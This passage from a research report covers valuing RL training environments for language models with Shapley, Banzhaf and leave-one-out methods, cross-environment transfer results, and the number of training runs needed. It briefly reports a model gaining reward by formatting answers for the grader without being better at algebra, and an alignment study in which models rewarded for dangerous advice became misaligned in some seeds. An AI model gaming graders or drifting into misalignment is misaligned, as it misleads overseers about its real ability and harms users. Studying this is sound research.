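An environment's Banzhaf value is also the average score of all sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets that don't. For A, that is 12.5 − 6.5 = 6. A lab can therefore train on randomly chosen sets and use every run to estimate every environment's value.

Spreading the weight over many scores lets their errors cancel. If each of the 1,024 scores for ten environments has an independent error of size $s$, the error is about 1.41$s$ for a leave-one-out value, 0.22$s$ for a Shapley value and 0.06$s$ for a Banzhaf value. But leave-one-out needs only 11 of the 1,024 training runs. If the lab instead used about the same total number of runs to repeat each of those 11 runs 93 times, the leave-one-out error would fall to about 0.15$s$, below Shapley's. So part of leave-one-out's reputation for noise comes from comparing it with methods that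 use many more runs. Near-duplicate environments are still harder for leave-one-out because the effect it measures for them is small.

### Choosing environments is a different job from sharing credit

Ranking environments by Shapley value and keeping the top few can select a bad combination. In the example, a lab with room for two environments would keep A and B, at 5.83 each, and score 11, the lowest of any pair. Either pair that includes C scores 14, and a random pair would average 13. Ranking by leave-one-out value gives a best pair here, but a lab with room for only one environment would then choose C, which scores 2 alone, over A or B, which each score 10.

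*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows more generally that, without restrictions on the outcome score, selecting data by Shapley value can be no better than selecting at random. Selecting by Shapley value works if each item has a fixed number of points and the score always rises with the total. Diminishing returns are allowed, as long as they depend only on the total. Near-duplicates violate this condition. A and B each score higher alone than C, so each would need more points than C. The pair A and B would then have to score higher than A and C, but it doesn't.

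Developers buy overlapping coding environments from many vendors, so they should expect such violations. They can use Shapley values to divide the credit for a finished mixture, but they should test a smaller mixture directly before adopting it.

### From single examples to whole sources

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated Shapley values over whole RL environments. The closest work estimates the value of languages in pretraining data and of collections of human preferences.

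Cao and colleagues trained 127 small models, one for every combination of seven languages, and calculated exact Shapley values for how much each language helped the model predict text in each of the seven. Japanese, for example, helped with Chinese much more than Spanish did. A lab could make a similar table of how much each environment contributes to each behavior. Cao and colleagues then put Shapley values for ten languages into a formula with diminishing returns and used it to choose a mixture. Summed over the ten languages, the resulting model's loss (its error in predicting text) was 24.11, compared with 24.44 for equal shares. The gain is modest, but it suggests that Shapley values can help with selection when something else accounts for diminishing returns.

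Training 127 models is affordable only when they are small, so Cao and colleagues also tried In-Run Data Shapley, a method by Jiachen Wang and others that needs a single run. At each training step $t$, it estimates how much the part of the update that came from language $i$ lowered the test loss, and it adds these estimates up:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \sum_t \eta_t \; g^{\text{test}}_t \cdot g_{t,i}$$

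Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient from language $i$'s examples in that step, and $g^{\text{test}}_t$ is the gradient of the test loss. The product is positive when training on language $i$ moves the weights in a direction that lowers the test loss. For one small step, the effects of different languages nearly add, so we don't need to evaluate every combination of languages.

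The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact values. Part of that agreement probably comes from the easy pattern that each language helps most with itself. The estimates may be less accurate about the size of each contribution. For German, the differences between estimated and exact values added up to 10.6. If those are raw losses, the total is nearly as large as the loss of a model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens, which is about 11.5. Errors that large can leave a ranking intact, but they would make payments based on the estimates too inaccurate to use.

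In RL the method has a deeper problem, because it follows only the run that happened. In the earlier example, the file environment raises the model's success rate on spreadsheets from 0.2% to 2%. The method credits the spreadsheet environment with what the model then learns from its successful spreadsheet rollouts. It credits the file environment only for the immediate effect of that environment's own updates on the test, not for making the later successes possible.

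Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found another way to avoid training every combination. They valued nine sources of preference data, which consist of prompts with a better and a worse answer. They trained one model per source, and estimated how likely a model trained on the set $S$ would be to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by adding up the separate changes:

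$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) \approx \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$. The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. With this formula, nine training runs replace 511. In tests on four families of models, the error from this shortcut was at most twice the difference between two runs with different seeds. The Shapley values were broadly similar under three automatic judges of answer quality, although two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out under one judge.

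The shortcut relies on training the model on one source after another, with each stage starting afresh from the previous result. Two near-duplicate sources then push the model twice in the same direction, whereas in ordinary mixed training the second would add little. The shortcut also only scores answers that someone has already written. Scoring in an RL environment requires the combined model to choose its own actions over many steps, which it can't do until someone has trained it.

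For large numbers of sources, regression may be more practical than Shapley values. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) split web text into 288 types and trained 1,024 small models on different mixtures. In each mixture, every type, with at most one exception, was either absent or at its maximum share. The paper fitted a linear formula to the results, and its coefficients give each type's value relative to the average type. This is similar to the Banzhaf comparison of runs with and without an item. When the mixtures stayed near the natural proportions of the web, the predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.39 with the real results, because the scores hardly varied. With the on-or-off mixtures, the linear formula predicted as well as the best nonlinear one. The mixtures it chose gave larger models 11% higher benchmark accuracy on average than those chosen by the best nonlinear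 rival.

If a linear formula with fixed points per item described the scores perfectly, each item would add the same amount to any set, and leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf would all give it the same value. The success of Baniecki and colleagues suggests that with hundreds of kinds of web text, good coverage of the possible mixtures matters more than the choice of rule. That choice is more likely to matter for RL environments that duplicate or depend on one another, because what each one adds depends on which others are in the set.

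### A Shapley value inside RL

*Action Shapley* (Ghosh and Dutta, January 2026) uses Shapley values in RL, but to value the data used to train a world model, not environments. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a system will respond to an action. The study covered five control tasks, such as resizing virtual machines and cooling a data center. Each task had between 5 and 15 players, and each player was a 24-hour recording of the system under one fixed setting. The outcome score was the total reward of an agent trained in the resulting simulator.

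Ghosh and Dutta save computing by starting from the full set of recordings and working down to smaller ones, stopping once the agent fails at its task. They report a saving of more than 80%, but their formula gives 50%, 75%, 75%, 98.4% and 99.9% for the five tasks, an average just under 80%. In four of the tasks, an agent trained on a high-value selection beat one trained on everything. However, 9 of 250 random selections of the same size did better still for data center cooling, as did 31 of 100 for database tuning. High values therefore led to good selections, but often not to the best one.

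The recordings were fixed in advance, so this approach avoids the main difficulty with language models, where removing one environment changes the rollouts in the others. But without certain recordings the agent never succeeded, which left no score to compare, so Ghosh and Dutta labeled those recordings "indispensable" instead of giving them a value.

A lab valuing environments would face a milder version of this problem, because Shapley's formula puts a lot of weight on models nobody would build. With ten environments, 30% of the weight in an environment's value falls on its contributions to sets of at most two others. Diehl and Wilson's point about rival training procedures matters most for sets this small. Suppose one defensible procedure for training on a single environment gives a score 20 points higher than another. Switching to the higher-scoring procedure for that one model raises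 the environment's Shapley value by 2 points and lowers each of the other nine by about 0.22 points, even though the model the lab sells hasn't changed.

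## What happens when a model is trained with and without an environment?

Public experiments on this question mostly use small models and a handful of environments. Researchers usually train a model on one environment and test it on several others. For each test, this gives the value of adding that environment to the bare model, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. A few studies also train on combinations of environments.

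### One environment at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each of five text environments and tested every resulting model on all five. The environments were WebShop (an imitation shopping site), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world of rooms, doors and balls). The table shows the changes in points from the starting score.

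| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting score* | *28.6* | *31.2* | *33.6* | *26.6* | *67.0* |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

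Training on an environment raised the score on that environment by an average of 41 points, but raised scores on the other environments by only 3.4. Five of the 20 effects on other environments were negative.

Among these five environments, similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Training on SearchQA helped with shopping. The starting model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. But training on shopping hardly helped with SearchQA. ALFWorld and BabyAI also look alike, since in both an agent goes through rooms to find and move objects, yet training on shopping or search raised the BabyAI score more than twice as much as training on ALFWorld did.

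Training on BabyAI hurt the 7B model most, cutting its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen2.5-3B trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. TextCraft also affected the two models differently. On average, it raised the 7B model's other scores by 6.65 points, the most of any environment, but lowered the 3B model's by 0.66.

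The damage from BabyAI mostly disappears if the model also trains on WebShop. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on pairs of environments, one after the other. It scored 86.4 on WebShop when BabyAI came second and 83.6 when BabyAI came first, compared with 86.5 after WebShop alone. For a lab that already has a shopping environment, adding BabyAI therefore lowers the WebShop score by 0.1 to 2.9 points rather than 18.3. BabyAI does more harm to skills that the mixture doesn't cover. A model trained on TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 on WebShop, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone.

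### Helpful to one model, harmful to another

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a more negative result with Llama-3.1-8B. They used four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle on a grid). In each run they trained the model on one environment for 150 steps, and they used three seeds per environment. Whichever environment the model trained on, it got worse on average at all three others.

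SciWorld's tasks are much like ALFWorld's but set in a laboratory instead of a house, yet training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score the most. The score fell from 18.0 to 10.0 after ALFWorld, to 13.0 after Sokoban and to 13.8 after WebShop. The paper describes this as stronger generalization from Sokoban than from the more realistic ALFWorld, which is true only in the sense that Sokoban lowered the score less. Since both lowered it, neither would have been useful to a buyer who wanted a better laboratory agent.

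The two studies even found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised Qwen2.5-7B's WebShop score by 5.7 points but lowered Llama's from 38.3 to 30.5. (Another table in the Llama paper gives 17.8 instead of 30.5.) One likely reason is that Llama, unlike Qwen, had first been fine-tuned on example rollouts from WebShop, SciWorld and ALFWorld, so it had more WebShop ability to lose. It was fine-tuned because it originally scored close to zero on WebShop and SciWorld.

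The same environment could look harmless or harmful depending on what the lab did in the previous stage of training. In a version of Llama that had received only 20 steps of RL on WebShop, Sokoban training cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0, while in the fine-tuned version the score fell only from 38.3 to 34.0. But the fine-tuning examples didn't include Sokoban, and the model's skill at Sokoban became more fragile. WebShop training barely changed the Sokoban score in the version without fine-tuning (12.5 before, 12.8 after), but cut it from 14.1 to 9.0 in the fine-tuned one.

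Liu, Guan and colleagues suspect that an environment preserves other skills better when its observations contain more text and its tasks take more steps. Four environments are too few to establish such a correlation, so they tested part of the idea directly. In about half of the rollouts, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the color of a wall in ALFWorld. This raised 11 of 15 scores on other environments and lowered three. When the fine-tuned model trained on WebShop, for example, its ALFWorld score rose from 21.9 to 25.8 with the extra details but fell to 17.0 without them. A value therefore applies to a particular version of an environment, and a supplier might be able to raise it without writing any new tasks.

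### Some skills improve with almost any training

Training on other domains can raise a model's math score nearly as much as math training does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 tasks from one domain at a time. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 25.7 points after math training, 24.2 after logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, 20.8 after science questions and 18.2 after a collection of other puzzles. Its logic score rose by 76.6 points after logic training, but by no more than 12.8 after training on any other domain.

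Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split in Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, using 3,000 tasks from each of six domains. Training on other domains readily improved math, code and science. The models got much better at logic, reading tables or predicting a program's output only when they trained in that domain. The researchers attribute the split to pretraining text, which is full of math, code and science, so RL on almost anything can bring out what the model already knows about them. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best average over 13 tests, which probably understates the harm to other domains by the end of training.

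This pattern should affect what a lab pays for an environment. If a math environment raises a bare model's math score by 25 points, a logic environment the lab already owns might have produced most of that gain. A logic environment is harder to replace, so its leave-one-out value is more likely to stay high in a large mixture.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) measured 16 transfers between domains with Qwen2.5-3B and automatically generated tasks, and 13 were positive. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%. Training on algebra lowered the score on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 45.6%, although in a companion experiment it raised the score on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%. A lab that judged the games by how well the model learned to play them would have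 missed their larger effect on algebra.

Some of that effect may come from the model learning to format its answers. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and a model that learns to put its answer where the grader checks can score higher without being any better at algebra.

A domain's name can also be a poor guide to which skills training in it improves most. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), math training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 15.8 points, while science training raised it by 11.1. Both runs lasted 400 steps, but the math run used 4,782 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and the science run used 1,141, partly because answers differ in length between domains. Science training therefore gave fewer points per step but about three times as many per GPU hour. Which environment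 is worth more for science depends on whether a valuation holds steps or compute constant.

### Every combination of three domains

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on math, code and logic puzzles in every combination. Their overall score is the average of seven tests: three in math, two in coding and two in puzzles.

| Trained on | All seven tests | The two coding tests |
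|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.50 | 67.46 |
| Math | 45.11 | 64.23 |
| Puzzles | 50.72 | 71.35 |
| Code | 35.78 | 73.95 |
| Math and puzzles | 48.36 | 44.90 |
| Math and code | 48.92 | 75.06 |
| Puzzles and code | 50.89 | 74.88 |
| All three | 56.57 | 73.64 |

The paper doesn't calculate Shapley values, but eight scores are enough to do so exactly:

| Data | Added alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out value |
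|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 13.61 | 8.23 | 5.68 |
| Puzzles | 19.22 | 12.02 | 7.65 |
| Code | 4.28 | 4.83 | 8.21 |

Code data is worth the least when added alone and the most when removed from the full mixture. The coding column of the previous table shows why. Math training alone lowered the coding score by 3 points and puzzle training alone raised it by 4, but the two together lowered it by more than 22. Adding code data to math and puzzles reversed this drop and barely changed the math and puzzle scores. The code data's leave-one-out value therefore comes entirely from the coding tests, and most of it comes from preserving a skill the model had before any RL.

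A lab that had trained on each domain separately would have seen code add 4 points and perhaps dropped it, with no warning of this collapse. The Shapley value also ranks code last, because it averages code's large effect in the full mixture with its small effects elsewhere, so here it would be a bad guide to what to cut. Each combination has only one reported result, so the small differences mean little, but a 22-point collapse is unlikely to be chance.

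The choice of tests also had a large effect. One puzzle test uses truth-teller puzzles from the same dataset as some of the training tasks, and puzzle training raised the model's score on it from 17.86 to 89.29. That test accounts for 10.2 of the 19.2 points gained from training on puzzles alone. Prompt format can matter even more. Li and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of the model on truth-teller puzzles and then tested it on MATH500, where it scored 73.2 with the prompt template used in training and 1.8 with Qwen's standard template. Evaluators using different templates could therefore disagree about whether the puzzles had slightly improved the model's math or ruined it.

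Code training lowered the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 50.8 but raised the instruction-tuned version's from 69.0 to 72.0. Li and colleagues found that the base model had picked up rigid habits from the code tasks, so the tests often couldn't extract its answers, and it may not have become any worse at math.

### When the environments come in sequence

Some labs train on one domain after another instead of mixing them, so an environment's value can depend on its place in the sequence. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on science scored 38.3 on a science test. Adding math tasks before the science training raised the score to 40.8 (+2.5 points), while adding the same tasks afterwards lowered it to 25.4 (−12.9 points).

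They also trained on sequences of three domains, once with math, science and puzzles and once with math, science and logic. In both sets, each of the three orders with math before science had a higher average score than any of the three with science before math. With logic as the third domain, the averages ranged from 65.6 to 70.0 when math came before science and from 56.3 to 62.7 when it came after. This consistency is better evidence that order matters than any single comparison, but the paper doesn't establish why it matters.

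Mixing the domains gave the best average in both sets. With logic included, the model trained on the mixture averaged 71.9 and scored 95.4 on the logic test, where a model trained only on logic scored 88.1. This advantage may come from a difference in how the researchers tested the models, because the logic-only model had scored 97.7 in a test during training.

Xi and colleagues report large order effects too, mainly on environments that the model never trained on. Training on either ALFWorld or WebShop alone raised the BabyAI score above its starting point of 67.0. Training on WebShop and then ALFWorld gave 76.3, but the reverse order gave 49.7. Training on all five environments one after another, in a few different orders, gave final scores close to those from mixed training, though the model lost some of what it had learned on ALFWorld and SearchQA.

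Since the Shapley value ignores training order, a lab that trains in stages has to include the schedule in its definition of $v(S)$. Otherwise a supplier could lose money because the lab moved that supplier's environment to an earlier week.

### Effects that appear only in combination

*To Mix or To Merge* found much less interference. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples and applied RL in five domains: math, coding, science, following instructions, and using tools in a simulated workplace. They trained one model on each domain for 400 steps and one on a mixture of all five for 1,000. The mixed model beat the specialist in six of nine tests and trailed by at most 2.3 points in the other three.

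The fine-tuning may explain why nothing here resembles the coding collapse Li and colleagues saw, since their model was not fine-tuned before RL. That explanation would also fit the Llama results, in which fine-tuning protected the skills its examples covered. Commercial labs normally fine-tune before RL, so experiments on base models may exaggerate how much training on one environment harms performance on others in practice.

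The tool-use results include a gain that would not appear in single-environment runs. Before RL, the model scored 50.1 on a tool-calling test. Training on any one of the four domains other than tool use changed the score by less than a point. Training on tool use alone raised it to 59.1, and training on the full mixture raised it to 60.7. The researchers suggest that the other domains become useful once the model has tool-use rollouts to learn from. The extra 1.6 points could be chance, but merging the weights of the tool-use and coding specialists gave a larger gain, reaching 62.3.

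Training on the mixture also made the model worse at checking its own work, which the nine tests didn't reveal. The researchers showed each model its own full reasoning on a problem and asked it to judge whether the answer was right. Before RL, the model's judging score averaged 83.3 across four sets of problems. The specialists averaged between 77.0 and 91.1, but the mixed model averaged only 58.1. A valuation based on the nine tests would have given the mixture a positive value and missed this decline. Even if the valuation had included judging, single-domain runs couldn't have shown which environments caused the decline.

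### Leaving one environment out

The design closest to valuing an environment inside a mixture is the set of leave-one-out runs by Mittal and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on text games. In Secretary, for example, the model sees candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The model plays ten related rounds of a game in a row, and the score is its total reward. Together with their other runs, this gives four scores per game:

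| Game tested | No RL | Trained on the other three games | Trained on this game only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 6.28 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 7.25 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.80 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 7.19 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games alone improved every score a little. It raised the Secretary score by only 0.08 points when the model had not also trained on Secretary, but by 2.35 points when it had. This is the same pattern as in the tool-use results, with a larger effect. Adding the three games to the bare model would therefore make them look nearly worthless for Secretary, while removing them from the full mixture would make them look quite valuable.

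These runs still don't give a game's leave-one-out value to the whole mixture, because Mittal and colleagues tested each reduced model only on the game they had removed. For hangman, the difference between 8.55 and 5.65 shows how much hangman practice improves hangman, but not whether the model without hangman got better or worse at the other three games, or at anything else. Filling in the table would take 12 more scores, three for each reduced model, and no further training. Buyers would care most about the missing scores, since labs buy environments to improve a model's work outside them.

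All these experiments are small compared with commercial training. The models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the studies cover three to six domains or environments (apart from the finer categories in Stojanovski and colleagues), and none removes one environment from a mixture of more than four. The large swings show that an environment's value can depend heavily on the model, the test and the rest of the mixture, but they don't show how large one environment's effect would be among forty. It would probably be much smaller, because each environment would get a small share of the training and others would cover many of the same skills. Removing one of three domains lowered the average score by 6 to 8 points in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but removing one of forty environments might change it by less than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

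## How many training runs does a trustworthy comparison need, and can cheaper tests stand in?

Chance affects every training run, so a run with an environment and a run without it can score differently even if the environment does nothing. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how large these chance differences are compared with the environment's real effect. For one environment in a large mixture, a lab usually can't afford enough runs, so it needs to know which cheaper tests it can trust.

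### Seeds, questions and checkpoints

A training run's seed fixes its random choices, such as the order of the tasks and the words the model samples in its rollouts. Averaging over more runs with different seeds reduces the error from these choices.

A test's limited number of questions adds another source of error. For a model that gets about half the questions right, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL training, gives 95% margins of plus or minus 16.3 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. One checkpoint of Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. Extra training runs don't reduce this error if all the models take the same test. Comparing two models question by question reduces it, because a batch of hard questions lowers both scores. If the models disagree on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error of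 the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 if they took separate tests.

A model's score on the same questions varies between runs because it samples its answers at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three math tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the widest spread on AIME'24, which has 30 questions. The upper end is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed about 9 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs of a small test, which takes far less compute than ten training runs.

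Developers also have to choose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2.2 points, the highest score will be 3.4 points too high on average. The choice of checkpoint mattered in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tested whether AI agents can improve language models. For the models that Claude Code trained, the math score at the final checkpoint averaged 58.7, with a standard deviation of 5.6 over three seeds. At the checkpoint that did best on a proxy measure, it averaged 61.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A lab should therefore fix the selection rule in advance and use it for both sides of the comparison.

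### How much repeated runs differ

Several papers repeated their RL runs with new seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) and *DAGent* (2026) did so for search agents, *PRIOR* (2026) and *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) for models that read images, *MLToolBench* (2026) for agents that develop machine learning systems, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for coding models. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs that also differed slightly in the checkpoint or learning rate.

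| Source | Model size | Runs | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SD-Search* | 3B | 5 | 0.8 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *PRIOR* | 7B | 3 | 0.2 and 1.1 overall, 3.4 on one test |
| *DAGent* | 8B | 3 | under 1.6 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8B | 3 | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9B | 3 | 0.3 |
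| *MLToolBench* | 35B | 3 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Averages over many tests are steadier than single tests because some of the errors cancel. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.03 points on an average of eight tests. Part of that low figure must be luck, because the math average and the average of the other tests had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.24. If the two were independent, the standard deviation of the overall average would be about 0.18.

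Other measurements show much more noise. Verma puts the figure for the book's own runs at about 5 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, rather than RL. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The noise here looks more like an occasional bad run than a steady spread.

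Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, the true standard deviation for any three-run entry in the table could be anywhere from about half to about six times the reported value.

### The number of runs

A standard formula gives the number of runs $n$ that a lab needs in each arm, meaning with the environment and without it:

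$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the effect to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\Delta = 1$, the formula gives 35.3, so the lab needs 36 runs per arm.

| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.5-point effect | 1-point effect | 2-point effect | 3-point effect |
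|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 142 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 5.0 | 1,570 | 393 | 99 | 44 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The smallest run counts are slightly too low because they assume that the lab already knows $\sigma$. If it has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs, detecting a 3-point effect takes five or six runs per arm instead of four. Mercor spent about $500,000 on one training run. At that price, the 72 runs needed to detect a 1-point effect would cost about $36 million.

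Using the same seeds in both arms may not make a comparison less noisy. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* compared two RL methods on three shared seeds and found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The standard deviation of these gains is 0.61, compared with about 0.47 expected if the runs were unrelated and each method's scores varied by the same amount as they did here. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, but shared seeds are unlikely to help much in RL because the rollouts soon diverge.

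Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of RL tasks by training an 8B model on one source at a time and averaging its scores on three agent tests. A single run was enough to identify the best source, a set of short Python problems, because even the worst of its three near-identical runs (21.7, 21.2 and 19.7) beat the runner-up, at 17.4. Single runs couldn't reliably rank the other six sources, which scored between 14.1 and 16.2, because that range is about as wide as the range across the best source's repeats. The model had scored 15.1 before any RL, so it isn't clear that those six sources helped.

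### When some runs go wrong and others don't

In alignment experiments, an average over seeds can describe a model that no run produced. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for giving dangerous advice and tried to keep the bad behavior from spreading. Before the RL, they trained the model on documents that described unsafe behavior as belonging to a special mode, marked by an invented token. The system prompt contained this token during RL but not during the tests. They tried several collections of documents and a simpler method, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that it is a misaligned assistant.

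Only one collection, which combined three types of unsafe behavior, kept misalignment low in every seed. The others, and inoculation prompting, each failed in at least one. Bad behavior could start rising sharply several hundred steps earlier in one seed than in another, and in some seeds it never did so within the 2,000 steps of training. In a second experiment that also rewarded the model for following precise instructions, that skill rose steadily in every run. A handful of runs may therefore be enough to measure an environment's effect on a skill but far too few to measure its effect on alignment.

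With outcomes like these, the lab should estimate how often a run goes wrong. After three clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the usual 95% bound). Telling a 50% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 39 runs per arm. The successful collection's clean record came from repeating the RL on top of a single earlier training run. When O'Brien and colleagues trained another model on a fresh set of documents of the same kind and size, the protection was drastically weaker, so that earlier stage also varies by chance.

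### One environment among hundreds

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on varying numbers of environments. Doubling the number from 256 changed the success rate by less than 2 points, so each added environment contributed less than 0.008 points on average. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting an effect that small would take more than half a million runs per arm.

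He and colleagues count each new combination of tools, stored data and grader as a new environment, so their units are often smaller than the products that suppliers sell. An environment can also contribute much more than the average, especially if nothing else in the mixture teaches the same skill. But even testing a product that contributes 0.15 points, almost 20 times that average, would take about 1,570 runs per arm.

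Testing environments in groups reduces the number of runs needed. If 20 such products overlap little, removing all of them lowers the score by about 3 points, which takes only about four runs per arm to detect. A supplier's whole catalog is a natural group, since a contract often covers all of it. But a group test can miss one harmful environment if the other 19 are good.

The other approach is to randomize. In each run, the lab includes every environment with a probability of one half, and afterwards it fits a regression:

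$$v = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \text{error}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if environment $i$ was in the mixture and 0 if it wasn't, and $\beta_i$ is the estimated value of the environment. A lab would need 1,476 runs to detect a 1-point effect for each of 40 environments by leave-one-out, with 36 runs of the full mixture and 36 more for each environment with that environment removed. If the effects simply add up, a well-balanced set of 72 random mixtures would give the same precision for all 40, because every run counts toward every estimate, as with the Banzhaf value.

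This design saves runs, but it measures an environment's effect in mixtures half the size of the real one. To get values closer to those in its real mixture, a lab could include each environment in 90% of the runs, which raises the total from 72 runs to about 200. Interactions are a bigger problem. If two environments do damage only in combination, as math and puzzle training did to coding in Li and colleagues' experiment, the formula spreads that damage over both or treats it as noise. With 40 environments, adding a term for each pair means estimating 780 more numbers. Testing all 40 at the 5% level will also make about two worthless environments look significant by chance.

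A lab could instead fit the regression to its past training runs, which requires no new ones. But the mixtures in those runs rarely vary in a useful way. If the lab added ten environments in the same month that it switched to a better base model, the regression can't separate their effects. Baniecki and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with web text. Their predictions were poor until they deliberately trained on very different mixtures.

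### Smaller models and simpler training

Small models can reveal broad patterns. He and colleagues compared three ways of adding data: more environments, more tasks, and more rollouts per task. At 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, adding environments helped most and adding rollouts helped least. Rankings of individual environments look less stable than this ranking of kinds of data. For example, training on BabyAI made Xi and colleagues' 7B model worse at shopping but made their 3B model better.

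Alignment results may transfer even less well. O'Brien and colleagues tested their method at three sizes, using supervised fine-tuning on dangerous advice. It worked at 120B, wasn't consistently effective at 30B, and at 550B reduced broad misalignment but not dangerous advice itself. They had tuned the settings only for the 120B model, so size may not explain the different results. A lab that tests on a small model and then trains a large one has the same problem.

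Small models can also be noisier, which reduces the compute they save. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation was up to 1.0 point at 7B and about half that at 32B. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the runs needed, which cancels most of the saving from using a model less than a quarter the size.

Shorter runs can't replace full ones when learning starts late. Verma found that reward and test scores trailed other signs of learning by roughly 50 to 100 steps, although that figure comes from one person's runs. The delays in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment were much longer. An environment could easily have passed a 200-step trial there and made the model misaligned several hundred steps later.

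Reward during training is a weak early indicator of an environment's value to the rest of the model's work, though it requires no extra testing. In Raoof and colleagues' experiment, the average reward on a set of bug-fixing tasks rose from about 0.21 to 0.46, while the three-test average ended at 15.6, only half a point above where it began. Reward can also fail to reveal that a model is getting worse. Verma's search agent held a steady reward of 0.50 while its real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

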